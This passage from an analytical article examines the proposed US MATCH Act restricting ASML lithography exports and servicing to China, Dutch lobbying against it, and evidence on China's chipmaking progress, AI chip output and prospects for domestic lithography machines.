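The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, put the sovereignty argument most bluntly in December. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said, adding that Dutch companies decide for themselves which countries they export to. The second claim goes too far, since ASML cannot ship an immersion machine out of the EU without a Dutch licence. The first is about who has the authority to restrict ASML, not whether tighter restrictions would be wise, so a Dutch government could agree with it and still adopt some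 of the American rules.

Jetten's campaign comes amid growing European concern about the American plans, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

When legislators moved in July 2026 to add the act and two other China measures to the annual defence bill, the Chinese government denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+ warned in October that ASML risks coming under pressure from both sides.

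### Where the bill stands

As of 7 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law, but it has a clear route to enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 in April. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who wants to block one part of the bill has to veto all of it.

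The two measures accompanying it cover chips rather than the machines that make them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies where such chips are. The conservative think tank American Compass and two allied groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final defence bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee is responsible for the Senate version of the act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. Congress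 is due to vote later in December, before the Republicans lose their majorities in January. Darroch writes that a scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has prompted fresh calls to stop China acquiring chip technology.

It is unclear which version of the act the defence bill will contain. American Compass says the version in the Senate's package of amendments is stronger than the text the House committee passed. For ASML, the difference could be three more months of sales and the chance to keep servicing some of its machines.

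Dutch ministers are using the remaining time to lobby. Sjoerdsma is cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington asking the administration and members of Congress for changes. Jetten has announced a direct appeal to Congress. He also plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026) and The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026).

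All three texts let an ally avoid direct American control if its own policies have "the same practical effect", and the Trump administration would judge whether they do. Jetten could therefore still negotiate the details of Dutch rules on immersion machines and servicing after a vote in Congress, though the rules would have to meet the standard Congress had set.

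## Do his claims hold up?

The MATCH Act could cost ASML half or more of its business in China, so Fouquet has a reason to oppose it. His claims are therefore worth checking against other people's evidence, though they may still be right. Some don't suit ASML, such as his claim that the EUV ban has held China back, since ASML would presumably earn a lot if governments lifted the ban. His claim that selling older machines keeps China dependent suits ASML very well, so it needs the most independent support.

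### Are the curbs economically motivated?

The design of the curbs offers some clues about officials' motives. A government that mainly wanted to help its own toolmakers would restrict the foreign machines that compete with theirs, while one mainly concerned with security would restrict whatever China can't make for itself, even if American companies lost sales too.

The lithography ban fits the security explanation better. ASML's only rivals in DUV are Japanese, so no American company would pick up the immersion sales it lost. American toolmakers might even suffer, because a Chinese factory that can't get lithography machines has less use for their equipment.

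The economic explanation works better for etching tools and for deposition tools, which lay down thin films on the wafer. In those markets, Applied Materials and Lam Research compete directly with Japan's Tokyo Electron, which can still service its tools in advanced Chinese factories while the two American companies cannot. ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. ASML's estimated €1.4 billion from service and upgrades in China was only about 4% of its total sales in 2025.

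American officials have also eased controls in exchange for commercial terms. For example, they suspended the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade deal. ChinaTalk adds that the Trump administration has considered rolling back chip controls, and describes disputes over sales of two Nvidia AI chips, the H20 and H200. But in these cases commercial interests pushed for looser controls, whereas Fouquet says they drive the pressure for tighter ones.

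Officials could still want tighter controls as something to trade away later. The MATCH Act would make that harder, but American negotiators who can't give up one control might get more in return for the others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress, about a different law, that being able to refer matters to Congress was "very useful" in talks with China.

Fouquet is therefore right that economics plays a part, and the bill's sponsors openly say so. But economic motives explain the rest of the bill better than they explain the immersion ban, which would hurt ASML most.

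### How far behind is China with the machines it has?

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip is made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took the chip apart with colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They compared it with a budget phone chip made on N6, an older process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 fits 107.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

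SMIC made the chip without EUV. The chip's closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so the wires and the gaps between them are each about 16 nanometres wide. An immersion machine can't print lines that fine in two exposures, but it can in four. For the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, SMIC appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart and then use deposition and etching to turn each one into four. This shifts much of the work from lithography to tools that Chinese companies already make well.

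The method makes SMIC's manufacturing considerably more complex and harder to control. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years ago. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, although Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of the gap to Huawei's designs. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds that the process falls well short of commercial 5-nanometre technology.

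Fouquet puts China 10 to 15 years behind, an estimate he repeated in November 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). That seems to fit China's lithography machines better than its chips. Huawei was already using TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, before American controls cut Huawei off. SMIC still can't match that process, so by this measure it is more than five years behind. On EUV, *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss put China about 15 years behind, but Zeiss makes ASML's optics and shares its commercial interest.

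Fouquet gave the same range in December 2024, so it makes more sense as a measure of how far China trails than as a forecast of how long it will take to catch up. A forecast should have fallen by about two years since then, but the gap stays the same if China advances only as fast as everyone else.

快科技's account of Fouquet's interview on Semafor's podcast also acknowledges that DUV machines can make some advanced chips through multi-patterning, despite its costs. AI chips matter most to Washington. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster chips. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6% at the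 top of Epoch AI's range.

Even that output depends on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the memory it uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
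| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips would use foreign memory. Many of Huawei's earlier processors also came from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these TSMC processors by getting around export controls, according to The Decoder. SMIC could therefore make fewer chips than Huawei's past sales suggest.

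SMIC's production is also slow and wasteful. Only about one in five of the AI chips it makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, meets the target specification, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, while TSMC needs about three months for comparable chips (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI says Huawei has cut each piece of silicon in its processors from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect.

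### Do the existing curbs suffice?

These figures support Fouquet's claim that China is far behind. They give weaker support to his conclusion that governments have done enough, because the main limit on Chinese AI chips may soon ease.

Epoch AI thinks that limit is HBM. CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that this will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Memory factories need lithography machines too, so any that ASML sells to CXMT would help remove the limit. This is a good argument for the MATCH Act, which would ban such sales.

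Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, instead emphasise SMIC's limited production capacity. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic in 2025, forecasting that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026; 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. But Huawei has to share the capacity with other designers, and low yields waste much of it. If SMIC's factories are the bottleneck, more immersion machines would ease it directly.

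Fouquet could answer that China would remain far behind anyway. Even on an optimistic assumption about memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process, so an earlier launch wouldn't mean that SMIC had caught up.

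But 12 to 18 million H100s would also be roughly 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. The existing curbs may well be enough if Washington wants American companies to have far more computing power than Chinese ones. If the goal is instead to deny the Chinese military enough chips for particular uses, the curbs could fail even if China remained far behind, so Nvidia's output is the wrong comparison.

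SMIC made N+3 work with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, Tom's Hardware reports. A ban on new sales would leave those machines in place, but it would stop China from adding machines that it could still be using for advanced chips many years from now.

### How close is China to making its own machines?

In 2024 neither SMEE nor Huawei had produced a commercially viable lithography machine, according to an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. By July 2026, the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was leading production of Chinese immersion machines. It had taken in teams from SMEE and another lithography company, Yuliangsheng, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), which cites Reuters and The Information. The programme aims to make about five machines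 in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines.

The 2027 target is only about a fifth of the 95 DUV machines China imported in 2025. It also doesn't specify quality. A Chinese machine with poor overlay could be useful for ordinary chips but nearly useless for multi-patterning.

EUV is much further off. In December 2025, Western media reported that a Chinese lab had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered older machines. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains why a prototype, or even a complete ASML machine, would not be enough. Engineers can learn about individual components by taking a machine apart, but not how to make thousands of processes work together, often within tolerances smaller than an atom, or how to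 build a network of suppliers. Running the machine reliably enough for a commercial factory takes further experience.

Epoch AI expects that China won't succeed in building advanced lithography machines until after 2030. ASML plans to increase its EUV deliveries from 44 in 2025 to about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 快科技. None of these machines can go to China, so its chipmakers will fall further behind in EUV capacity even if Chinese engineers make steady progress.

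### Would wider curbs speed up Chinese rivals?

A ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers, in addition to the urgency that Fouquet predicts. Those customers would help them improve new lithography machines, because toolmakers can find and fix faults when factories use the machines.

Fouquet told Semafor that a country with no hope of getting the technology might put two or three times as much effort into developing it, according to 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026). He also said ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years. That sounds too high if he was counting Japanese machines, but Chinese lithography companies have won very little of the market. It is harder to know whether ASML's sales kept them out or their own machines weren't good enough.

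AI chips are a rough comparison. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's market share in China has fallen to zero, and Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, Tom's Hardware reports. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI also describes a process much like the one Fouquet predicts, in which export controls push Chinese AI companies towards Huawei's chips and the problems they run into help Huawei improve its software.

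But Epoch AI says this process has barely begun and that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can. It expects Nvidia's advantage in raw performance per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Controls seem to have helped Huawei win customers without helping it catch up, though the worldwide AI boom would have increased its sales anyway. If the same happened in lithography, China would gain a large toolmaker whose machines were still much worse than ASML's.

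A Chinese competitor created by a ban could take a lot of business from ASML, especially in machines for mature chips. It would worry Washington much less, because American policy is mainly about advanced chips. Fouquet's commercial interest matters because he may be right that a ban would create a serious competitor for ASML but wrong that it would damage American security.

#### China was already trying

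China began trying to replace foreign tools long before the present curbs. SMEE dates from 2002, and the Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that industry observers now consider the move to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in making the curbs look futile. But Aishengna's plans also suggest that Chinese chipmakers will try domestic machines while they can still buy from ASML.

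Fouquet can reply that China is trying harder now. SMEE spent two decades without producing a competitive immersion machine, and production began only after the US and the Netherlands tightened their controls. Huawei has also launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier. The timing fits his argument, but lithography machines take so long to develop that Chinese ones might have appeared around now anyway.

Selling China older machines may not keep it dependent either. Analysts told Fortune (2024) that Chinese companies might use less advanced chips to work towards better ones and eventually replace Western technology. In that case, the sales Fouquet wants to protect would help Chinese companies become the competitors he fears.

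#### What China would lose in the meantime

China could also lose years of production under a ban before its own toolmakers caught up. Suppose, for illustration, that China would otherwise keep importing 95 DUV machines a year, that a ban stopped all these imports from the start of 2027, and that domestic production doubled every year after reaching 20 a year.

| Year | Domestic machines | Shortfall against 95 imports |
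|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 75 |
| 2028 | 40 | 55 |
| 2029 | 80 | 15 |
| 2030 | 160 | None |

China would go without 145 machines, about a year and a half of imports at the 2025 rate. The MATCH Act would still allow some sales of dry machines, which would reduce the shortfall, as would stockpiling. The industry group SEMI calculated that China probably spent more on chip equipment in the first half of 2024 than Taiwan, South Korea and the US combined, as it prepared for tighter controls. But early Chinese machines would probably be slower and less accurate than ASML's, so 95 of them wouldn't replace 95 imports. Fouquet's position is justified on security grounds only if the harm from faster Chinese development outweighs China's loss of machines.

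A ban on servicing could do more damage, and sooner. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected tools could stop working within a year. But ChinaTalk itself doubts the factories would halt suddenly, since Chinese companies could hire the local engineers who already maintain the machines.

Spare parts would be harder to replace. The lasers for DUV machines usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised suppliers already copy many other parts. It is unclear, according to ChinaTalk, whether Washington would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers to China.

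Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced factories, according to ChinaTalk, so Chinese companies could quickly take over the market if foreign tools were banned. But it also says that if ASML's lithography machines in China stopped working, advanced chipmaking there might not recover for some years. Fouquet's warning is therefore more convincing for the tools that ASML's American and Japanese peers sell than for ASML's own.
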